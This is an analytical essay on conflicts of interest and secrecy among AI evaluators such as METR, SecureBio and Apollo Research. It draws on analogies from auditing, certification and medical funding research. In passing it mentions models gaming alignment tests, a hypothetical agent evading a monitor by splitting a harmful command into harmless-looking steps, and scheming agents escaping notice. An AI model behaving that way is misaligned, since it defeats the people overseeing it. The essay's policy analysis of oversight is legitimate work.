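A reader of the executive summary commented that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This fairly described a voluntary pilot in early 2026, and it explains how an evaluator that charges nothing can still have a self-interest threat, since METR has an interest in future access.

Evaluators have since gained a little bargaining power. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so it would now be embarrassing for Anthropic to have none. But a developer can still choose among evaluators. By October, Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was talking to several others. An evaluator that demanded too much in negotiations over publication could lose its place to one that demanded less.

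### A verdict without most of its evidence

The November assessment is the clearest case of a trade between access and openness. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

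METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most persuasive in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

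METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. This makes the loss more serious, because the public needs more than one team's interpretation when competent people could disagree. If the evidence had clearly pointed one way, a summary from a trustworthy reader would have been nearly as good as the evidence itself.

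Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made a similar argument six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI developers is premature. Companies do not make standard claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to game those tests. Cotra concludes that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque expert judgement.

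Mowshowitz was more forgiving. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report, and he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether METR could have got better terms, but without heavy redactions there may well have been no report.

The public also learned something from the redacted work that it would not otherwise have known. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in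 the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 2. Softening a statement this way only requires removing a doubt, not deleting a result or lying. METR could detect the change because it had both versions. Anthropic had also given it redacted and unredacted drafts in 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator that sees only the redacted version cannot tell readers whether the redactions matter.

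Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

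Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still show the material privately to a parliamentary committee. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

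### Whom does the secrecy protect?

Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding information about its safety work. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason is about protecting the public and the second is about protecting the company, but the November redactions are hard to assign to just one. A training method that improves Anthropic's models is a valuable trade secret. Keeping it from competitors may also make the public safer if, as Anthropic's chief executive believes, AI is advancing dangerously fast.

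The redactions therefore cannot show which motive was stronger, because a company with either motive would have made them. Anthropic's response to Byrne's second request, to show the evidence to a committee of MPs in confidence, would reveal more. The committee does not train AI models, so showing it the evidence would speed up competitors only if somebody leaked it. A developer concerned only with public safety should be willing to look for a secure way to share the evidence with people responsible for that safety. If Anthropic refuses this too, the commercial explanation will look stronger, although a fear of leaks would not be unreasonable.

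The distinction is easier to apply in biology. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause harm. It decides what counts by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or by checking the material against BioTIER, a list of what AI models should refuse to provide. The developer whose model is being tested doesn't make this decision. SecureBio shows each developer the report before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

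An evaluator can cite this rule when a client applies the word "confidential" too broadly. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 12 of 200 attempts after a tester bypasses its safeguards. Details of the bypass would help attackers, so SecureBio has reason to withhold them. A description of the developer's unreleased safety filter might be a trade secret. The figure of 12 in 200 is neither a detail of the bypass nor a trade secret, so the developer could not use its right of review to remove it.

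SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that the developer cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context. Developers usually describe outside tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and can choose which sentences to quote. A separate report makes selective quotation easy to spot. SecureBio promises to state in its report which version of the model it tested, whether its access was sufficient and whether any redactions affect its conclusions. It also corrects its reports when it finds errors or changes its mind.

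The policy still leaves SecureBio considerable discretion. SecureBio decides when disclosure is "appropriate", and plans separate reports on unreleased models only when they are "necessary and helpful". An evaluator hoping for a grant renewal or a licence sale might be less willing to judge a separate report necessary. Readers could detect this only if they knew about all of SecureBio's assessments, including those without a public report.

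SecureBio also uses secrecy to keep its tests valid. If a developer trains a model on the test questions, a high score shows only that the model has seen them. SecureBio therefore keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with nobody. If a model scored 80 percent on the shared questions and 60 percent on equally difficult hidden ones, SecureBio would suspect a leak. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot correct a model one question at a time.

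Keeping test questions secret protects the public because it makes a reassuring score harder to fake. It also protects SecureBio's income, since SecureBio licenses evaluations to developers and could hardly sell questions that were free online. Both reasons favour secrecy, so there is no need to work out which one motivated SecureBio. They would conflict if another scientist wanted to check whether the questions measured dangerous knowledge. Sharing a sample in confidence would do little harm to the test, so a refusal would look commercially motivated.

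### What staff may say

An evaluator's own rules can keep information out of public debate before any developer asks. METR labels documents and chat channels with one of six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Staff use an unreleased model's codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them that they can reveal information by confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, or by betting on public forecasting sites about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

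METR's staff may say that a developer's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should not say that no developer has a model close to being able to do a certain task, because listeners might take this as inside knowledge. These rules stop employees from spreading hints that nobody can check, but they also limit what some of the best-informed people in the field can say in public. If a METR researcher privately saw something alarming in an unreleased model, legislators would have to wait for METR's official report, which the developer might have redacted.

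Little of this secrecy benefits METR itself financially. METR shares its methods, tasks and software more widely within the organisation than it shares information about models, and it eventually publishes much of this work. It does not sell a monitor, so it would lose no money if a competitor copied its methods, and the copying might help its mission.

### What a product adds

Apollo Research decides how openly to share each piece of work by weighing its benefits against its risks, a practice it calls "differential publishing". Every new project starts at the most restricted level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to argue for it. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from what it publishes. It published these norms in November 2025, two months before it announced that it was becoming a company, and justified them by the danger its research might pose if misused.

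The justification is sound for some of Apollo's work. A detailed account of how a model evaded a monitor could help people who want to misuse AI, and a future model might learn from it in training. But the same account could also help a rival vendor or make customers doubt Watcher. Since January, both the safety and the commercial concerns have applied to the same documents, and Apollo decides which level each project gets. Even a sincere belief that a finding is dangerous may be easier to hold when publishing it would also hurt sales.

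Apollo's rule keeps findings private by default, which makes any effect of commercial work on publication hard to notice. A finding can stay private because nobody found time to argue for its release. A growing company with paying customers is often short of time, so it might publish less without anyone deciding to conceal anything. If staff instead published everything unless someone objected, a commercial objection would have to come from a particular person, who might have to defend it.

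Apollo's output so far gives little support to the worry that commercial work changes what is published. Apollo has published advice on writing instructions for monitors and a comparison of 16 models, both of which a competitor could use. It also disclosed that OpenAI had narrowed the embedded pilot. Its norms rule out work that would misrepresent its results and bar anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. But publications can't show what an organisation has held back. A stronger sign would be whether Apollo publishes Watcher's failures as readily as it published the flaws it found in Anthropic's monitor.

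Suppose Apollo's researchers discover that an agent can evade Watcher by splitting a harmful command into ten harmless-looking steps. Publishing immediately would expose customers to attack, so a short delay while engineers fix the fault would protect the public as well as the company. Once Watcher could detect this method, its customers would be mostly safe from it, but other vendors' monitors might still miss it. If Apollo told those vendors, it would make many more agents safer but lose a selling point. METR would not face this choice because it has no monitor to sell.

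## Can an organisation fairly test products like the one it sells?

An organisation finds it harder to decide whether to warn other vendors about a flaw if it also tests their products. Apollo Research was in this position in 2026, when it sold Watcher while testing the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own coding agents. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had adopted Apollo's recommendations and that lessons from such tests would inform Watcher.

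Apollo can face three conflicts of interest because it both evaluates oversight products and sells one, Watcher. It has already evaluated products that compete with its own. It has also learned about those products by working with their makers, though outsiders can't tell whether it learned anything confidential. If a developer used Watcher, Apollo might also have to evaluate a system that its own product protected. This third conflict is only a possibility so far, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to be a Watcher customer.

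### How far the products compete

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents come with monitors, so Apollo Research has to explain why anyone should pay for its own monitor, Watcher. *Hand more work to AI agents, securely* says that Watcher applies one policy to all the agents a company uses, whoever made them, and records every action it blocks. This might appeal to a company that uses five makes of agent, but one that uses only Anthropic's agent and trusts its monitor has less reason to buy Watcher. OpenAI tells users not to treat its monitor as a guarantee of security, which is another reason they might want a second one.

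Apollo also depends on Anthropic and OpenAI in other ways. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, Watcher works with both developers' coding agents and by default uses their models to judge what an agent does, although customers can choose other models. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore Apollo's clients, competitors and suppliers at once. Apollo does best commercially if companies trust the two developers' agents enough to use them but are unwilling to rely on the built-in monitors alone.

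### Judging a competitor's product

People usually worry that a paid tester will be too lenient, but one that sells a competing product also has a reason to be harsh. Suppose a developer pays Apollo $200,000 to test its monitor. Apollo then praises the monitor in public, and ten companies cancel $50,000 subscriptions to Apollo's own product, Watcher, because they think they no longer need it. Apollo loses $500,000, more than twice its fee. A harsh public report would protect those subscriptions, but the developer might not hire Apollo again.

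Apollo has not behaved like a vendor trying to discredit its competitors. It gave Anthropic advice meant to improve a monitor that competes with Watcher, and published general lessons that any vendor can use. A tester could also be biased in a less obvious way, by leaving out the fault that its own product handles best, or by stopping once it had enough for a respectable report. There is no sign that Apollo did either, but only a second tester examining the same monitor would be likely to notice.

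Apollo Research's published conflict-of-interest rules exclude anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated, but they do not mention competing products. Under these rules, an Apollo employee who owned shares in Apollo but none in Anthropic could test Anthropic's monitor, even though her shares might gain value if customers distrusted the monitor. Apollo may have other rules that cover this, because it published only part of its internal policy, before it launched Watcher.

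Apollo's board offers some protection. One of its three seats belongs to a "mission director" who, according to Apollo Research, is independent of the company and its funders. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified to the Senate alongside Hobbhahn, and his seat makes his testimony a less independent check on Hobbhahn's. A mission director could object to a plan to use client work to help Watcher, but the other two directors could outvote him, and the board is unlikely to hear about a finding that a tester quietly left out.

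### Learning a competitor's secrets

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) addresses this problem for training runs rather than monitors. It distinguishes two kinds of valuable information. Some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk, and a developer can protect it by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. Other information, such as a detail of an algorithm, fits into a few sentences. No technical control can make an evaluator forget it, and the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

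Such an agreement works best against copying. Suppose a researcher testing a developer's monitor learns that the developer's engineers spent four months on an approach that failed. When a colleague at her own company later proposes the same approach, she suggests trying something else, perhaps without remembering where her doubts came from. She has not copied or revealed anything, but her company has saved four months of work.

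Apollo Research points out that other industries already give outsiders access to valuable secrets. Financial auditors see unpublished results, security firms examine critical software, and chip factories make competing clients' designs. The chip factory comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, sells no chips of its own design, which is one reason competing designers trust it with theirs. Apollo sells a monitor, and its monitoring researchers and product staff work as one team.

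Embedded evaluation would increase the risk. In October, Apollo Research announced that it was moving from external tests of monitors to embedded evaluations, which it expects to give a fuller picture of how a developer's monitoring works. Evaluators with an employee's access would learn far more about a developer's monitors than an outside tester could. Apollo could properly use the part it was free to publish, but outsiders could not check which lessons it had used in Watcher.

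### Judging a system that Watcher protects

The self-review threat would be greatest if a developer bought Watcher for its internal agents and then asked Apollo whether a scheming agent could escape notice. If Watcher had missed something, Apollo would have to criticise its own product in a report that Watcher's other customers might read. Customers can change how severe an action must be before Watcher blocks it, so Apollo could instead blame the developer's settings, perhaps correctly. An evaluator with no product at stake would find it easier to question whether the default settings were good enough.

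A milder version of this problem could arise without any sale of Watcher. Anthropic has already changed its monitor on Apollo Research's advice, and Apollo planned to repeat such tests as developers released new versions. If Apollo tests Anthropic's monitor again, it will partly be testing its own recommendations. Without meaning to, it might overrate the changes it suggested and overlook faults it missed the first time.

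### The case for combining the roles

Few people can test a monitor well, and those who have built one know things that other testers have to guess. For example, they know that false alarms can make a monitor useless. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a long session and the monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, it will interrupt the user 20 times, and the user may switch it off. A tester who counts only missed attacks could push a developer towards a monitor with this many false alarms.

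Vendors also see how agents fail in ordinary use. According to Apollo Research's *Let engineers move fast—without compromising security*, Apollo has analysed tens of thousands of records of real coding agents, found more than 40 recurring kinds of failure, and used them to set Watcher's defaults. The same knowledge can make its tests of other companies' monitors more realistic. Lessons from clients can also improve Watcher. If Apollo learned about a general problem from a client but could not tell its own engineers, Watcher's customers would be less safe, and only Apollo's competitors would gain much.

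Apollo adds that an outside evaluator can apply what it learns across several developers, whereas each developer knows only its own systems. This is a good argument for specialist evaluators, but they can do this without selling a monitor. METR sells none, and one of its employees still found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. In his own essay, *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn also favours outsiders because they have "purer incentives" than AI developers. An outsider with a competing product has less of this advantage.

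*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the developers of evaluations in two steps that identify who is both capable and suitable. Apollo is clearly capable of testing monitors, and its product raises doubts only about its suitability. The paper also notes that developing an evaluation and conducting it are sometimes hard to separate. Apollo could design a test of monitors and let somebody else run it. That would use Apollo's expertise and reduce its influence over the result, but the test may still concentrate on the failures that Apollo's own product catches.

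### What certifiers may not do

Certifiers check whether an organisation's management system (its procedures for something such as quality or information security) meets a published standard. They must themselves follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In November 2025, Apollo Research was working towards two management system certificates, so any accredited certifier that inspects Apollo will have to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1.

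European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* quotes the main rule. A certifier may not offer management system consultancy, and neither may any other part of the same legal entity or any organisation it controls, so moving the consultants into a subsidiary doesn't avoid the ban. The ban covers sales to anyone, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, links the ban to the risks of "own interest" and "self-assessment", which accountants would call self-interest and self-review threats.

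Consultancy here includes giving specific advice or solutions for setting up a management system. A certifier can tell a client that its records fall short of the standard, but not how to rewrite its procedures. Apollo went further when it made a recommendation for each area for improvement in Anthropic's monitor. If a monitor were a management system and Apollo a certifier, those recommendations would have counted as consultancy.

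The standard is slightly more flexible when the advice comes from a separate body that has a relationship with the certifier. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* explains that a recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying the client. In AI, this wait could leave a developer with few eligible testers. If only five organisations could test monitors competently, and a developer took advice from two new ones each year, four of the five would be barred from judging its monitor by the end of the second year. Scarcity is a problem even for ordinary certifiers, some of which rely on contracted auditors who mostly also work as consultants.

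Two other clauses are closer to Apollo's business. The American accreditation service IAS (2021) lists a rule that a certifier may not certify another certifier's quality management system, which is the closest the standard comes to banning a certifier from judging a competitor. IAS also lists a warning that doing internal audits for a certified client is a significant threat to impartiality. A monitor is more like a permanent internal audit than a consultant's advice, and Apollo tells customers they can use Watcher's records to show auditors and regulators that their controls work.

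Certifiers also have to be careful about advertising. European Accreditation's *Question 47.1* considers whether a certifier markets itself as linked to a consultancy just by sharing part of a brand name with it. Apollo openly links its two businesses, promising Watcher's customers "the expertise behind frontier model evaluations".

### ISS and the companies it judges

In finance, American regulators have long allowed a closer combination of selling and judging. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser, recommends how investors should vote at shareholder meetings and also sells services to the companies that hold those meetings. A company could pay ISS for advice on its executives' pay, and ISS would then advise shareholders on whether to approve that pay. ISS keeps its corporate business in a separate subsidiary behind a firewall.

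In *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, Li (2018) tested whether the arrangement made ISS more favourable to companies' managers. ISS's main competitor, Glass Lewis, sold its advice only to investors, according to the economics publication ProMarket. Li found that when Glass Lewis began covering a company that ISS already covered, ISS showed less favouritism towards management on most types of proposal. This suggests that the firewall had not prevented favouritism before.

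Glass Lewis might have chosen companies where ISS was about to become stricter anyway. Li partly addressed this, finding that neither the cost of covering a new company nor earlier bias in ISS's recommendations explained the results. The study is about leniency towards companies that may be clients, so it provides little evidence on whether a tester would be too harsh on a competitor.

The result seems to conflict with the evidence on credit raters, whose ratings became less accurate as Fitch grew. The two cases probably differ because Fitch competed for fees from the companies it rated, while Glass Lewis competed for fees from the investors who relied on its advice. A second tester of monitors would therefore be a better check on Apollo if users or donors paid it, rather than the companies selling the monitors.

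### Where Apollo's combinations would fall

The table sets Apollo's position beside the nearest rule or practice in another field.

| Combination | Treatment elsewhere | Apollo's position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging a competitor | Certifiers may not certify each other's quality management | Has tested two competing monitors |
| Using one client's secrets to help another business | Non-disclosure agreements usually forbid it | Uses lessons from client work; no evidence that it has used secrets |
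| Advising on a system, then judging it | Banned for certifiers, with a two-year wait after advice from a related body | Has advised Anthropic; would apply to a repeat test |
| Running a client's internal checks, then judging the client | Banned for American auditors; a significant threat for certifiers | Possible if a developer buys Watcher |
| Selling services to a company and judging it for others | Allowed for proxy advisers, with separation | Tests developers' models and could sell them Watcher |

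Apollo would not meet most of the certifiers' rules, but those rules may be too strict for its work so far. Apollo has not certified anyone's monitor, and Britain's AI Security Institute considers the science not yet mature enough for independent evaluations to certify that an AI system is safe. Apollo's work for Anthropic looks more like consulting. Consultants routinely advise companies that compete with one another, and a developer that invites a competing vendor to test its monitor knows about the conflict of interest.

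The difficulty begins when others rely on the results. Apollo Research suggests that its tests of monitors could in time provide stronger security guarantees "through independent testing". A bank that chose a monitor because of such a guarantee would be relying on Apollo much as an investor relies on ISS. Under even the lenient rules for proxy advisers, Apollo would then be expected to separate its testers from the people who build and sell Watcher. Apollo has deliberately joined its monitoring research to its product, so it would have to partly separate the two or leave the guarantees to an organisation that has no monitor of its own.

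## Do outsiders trust research less when the researchers sell products?

Even if Apollo separated its testers from the people who sell Watcher, banks and legislators would still have to believe that the separation worked. Much of the evidence on how much commercial ties reduce trust comes from medicine and economics. In AI, one well-documented loss of trust involved Epoch AI, a non-profit that had built a mathematics test for a developer.

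### The FrontierMath affair

In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard set of problems for comparing AI models. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, from The Decoder, reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote it. The problems were new and unpublished, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2 percent of them, but on 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent (Fortune, 2025). That day, in a new version of its paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

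One of Epoch's contractors then complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had made contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems, but had not told them that OpenAI was paying. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers, and knew of no agreement that would stop OpenAI from training on them.

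Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Besiroglu said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was responsible for some of the secrecy. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

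None of this showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model independently. Epoch was preparing 50 problems for this test and would withhold the solutions from OpenAI. A model that can solve 25 percent of such problems would usually score between about 13 and 37 percent on a set of 50, so the test could detect only a large inflation of the score.

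Some commenters on the contractor's post worried that OpenAI could use the problems to speed up its research even if it never trained on them. It could test many small experimental models on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score. One commenter thought that some mathematicians had contributed because they wanted to warn the world about dangerous AI, and that they had unknowingly helped to build it faster.

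Another commenter objected to the concealment, not to Epoch taking OpenAI's money or giving it the solutions, and predicted that people would stop trusting Epoch. The affair is therefore only weak evidence that commercial work itself makes people trust an organisation less. Epoch might have avoided much of the anger by naming its client in November.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It kept OpenAI as a client, and OpenAI commissioned even harder problems. Epoch lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath and $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. These grants are a sign that at least one large donor still has confidence in Epoch, but they are not evidence that mathematicians would contribute again or that OpenAI's competitors accept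 the benchmark as fair.

### How doctors read industry-funded trials

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 doctors summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that the doctors had more confidence in rigorous trials and less confidence in company-funded trials.

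The doctors discounted company-funded trials even when the trials were large and well designed. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) describes them as half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. However, the trial summaries that named a company also disclosed the lead author's financial ties, so the doctors may have been reacting partly to those ties.

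Kesselheim and colleagues were troubled by this. They argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on NEJM's website, took the doctors' side and noted that they had known the study was about funding disclosures.

Two other experiments hid their purpose and did not find the same distrust. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. Those who saw that a company had funded it rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 and the others at 4.76, which could easily be chance. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners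 summaries of real trials. Disclosing both the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points out of 10. That drop could also be chance, but the experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect.

Asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the Dutch psychiatrists agreed strongly, rating the statement 8 out of 10 on average. But they had not applied this belief to the summary they were given. Readers of AI research may behave the same way. An engineer reading Apollo's latest paper might never think about Watcher, whereas a legislator who has just heard a lobbyist call the paper an advertisement would read it with Watcher in mind.

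### Which ties cost the most trust

Barrios and colleagues surveyed academic economists and 1,500 American adults. They described a research finding, asked how much respondents believed it, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how this changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28 percent. The table gives some results by type of conflict.

| What people learned about the research | Change in trust |
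| --- | --- |
| An interested company gave the author a research grant | −34% |
| An interested company paid the author a consulting fee | −40% |
| The consulting fee was $10,000 | −37% |
| The consulting fee was $1 million | −44% |
| A company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results | −52% |
| A company supplied the data and gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |

The researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20 percent fall and "seriously" less as a 50 percent fall, so the comparisons between conflicts are more reliable than the exact percentages. Respondents also knew the survey was about conflicts of interest, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary readers.

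Making the fee a hundred times larger reduced trust by only seven more percentage points. If people react to AI evaluators in the same way, a small contract would reduce trust almost as much as a large one. FAR.AI's 10 percent cap on money from developers would then do more to protect its finances than its reputation.

The company's right to review the results reduced trust more than a million-dollar fee did. Readers might therefore trust METR's unpaid October review, which Anthropic could veto or redact, less than a paid report that the client could not change.

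Specialists were more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. When a paper on financial trading was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15 percent among financial economists and by 36 percent among economists who study competition between companies. When a paper on a supermarket merger was by someone who had been an expert witness in a similar case, the financial economists were more suspicious. Alignment researchers, many of whom know Apollo's staff, may therefore underestimate how much its sales affect outsiders' trust.

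### Earned and misplaced distrust

Readers are right to distrust research with a conflict of interest to the extent that the conflict makes it less accurate. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews of medical research and found that company-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was much smaller for randomised trials than for observational studies, perhaps because a trial's design leaves researchers fewer choices. A commercial tie is likewise more worrying when evaluators decide whether a transcript shows scheming or confusion than when they run an AI test with hidden questions and a fixed scoring rule, because the first task leaves them many more choices.

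Readers can also discount a vendor's findings too much. Suppose 20 of 100 models scheme, and a test catches 16 of them. An evaluator with nothing to sell wrongly accuses 4 of the 80 honest models, so 80 percent of its accusations are right. A vendor of monitors is quicker to see scheming and wrongly accuses 8, so 67 percent of its accusations are right. A legislator who knew these figures should trust the vendor's accusations somewhat less than the evaluator's. But if she ignored the vendor's accusations completely, she would think an accused model had a 20 percent chance of being a schemer when the real chance was 67 percent.

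How much outsiders discount a vendor's report should also depend on what it concludes. If a vendor of oversight products reports that a model is safe, and the model's developer isn't a client, the finding goes against the vendor's commercial interest and deserves more trust than a report from the same vendor that a model is unsafe.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest warns readers, but it does not remove the bias and can increase it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) demonstrated this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with an experiment that Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes in detail. Students estimated the value of a jar of coins after seeing it for about ten seconds from a few feet away, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. The students earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others earned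 more when the student's estimate was too high. Some of the students with these conflicted advisers received a note in large bold type explaining how their adviser was paid, and the rest received no warning.

| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
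| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between their answers and the advice grew by only about $2.50. They made larger errors with disclosure than without it and probably earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

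Inflated advice sometimes moved people closer to the truth in the experiment, because the jars held $18.16 on average and most people guessed too low. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

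Loewenstein and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure might lead advisers to give worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

People may also find it harder to refuse advice after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. In another experiment, advisers could win a prize by steering people towards the worse of two lotteries. Among people who received this bad advice, 52 percent followed it when the adviser's interest was hidden and 81 percent when the adviser disclosed it. After the disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it because this would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were far less likely to follow it if they learned about the conflict privately from somebody else. A regulator who meets regularly with an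 evaluator might feel some of this pressure, but a stranger reading the evaluator's report would not.

Students who advise strangers for a few dollars are in a very different position from researchers who publish under their own names. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments on disclosure have produced conflicting results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Any bias in AI evaluation is more likely to be unintentional. An evaluator that discloses its monitor business gives readers a reason for caution, but they still cannot tell which of its many small judgements the business affected.

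### What people want from AI evaluators

The public seems to prefer outside evaluators to developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites polling in which Americans favoured evaluation by independent experts over companies' self-assessments, and even over direct government testing. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, the most popular idea was that an unbiased third party should issue the labels. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that a credible evaluator needs "visible independence" from the organisation it evaluates.

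However, these sources compare outsiders with developers, and Apollo is an outsider whether or not it sells Watcher, so they do not measure how much trust an outside evaluator loses by selling a product. Direct evidence on that is scarce. Developers have also been uncertain about whom to trust. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of clear frameworks for deciding which evaluators are trustworthy, and on which subjects.

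Apollo has not been shut out of public debate since it changed its legal form. Hobbhahn testified before a Senate subcommittee eight months after the change, alongside the president of METR, though the invitation doesn't show that the senators trusted Apollo's research. Commenters on Hobbhahn's essay mostly argued about whether a safety company would stay true to its purpose, rather than whether they would believe its findings.

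Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving officials the same report on a model, telling half of them that the report's authors sell monitors and the other half that the authors are funded by grants, and asking them all how credible they find it. As the studies of doctors show, the officials should not know what the experiment is about.

### The case for trusting a vendor

Selling a product could also make an organisation more credible, because a vendor with many customers has a reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) ran their own coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

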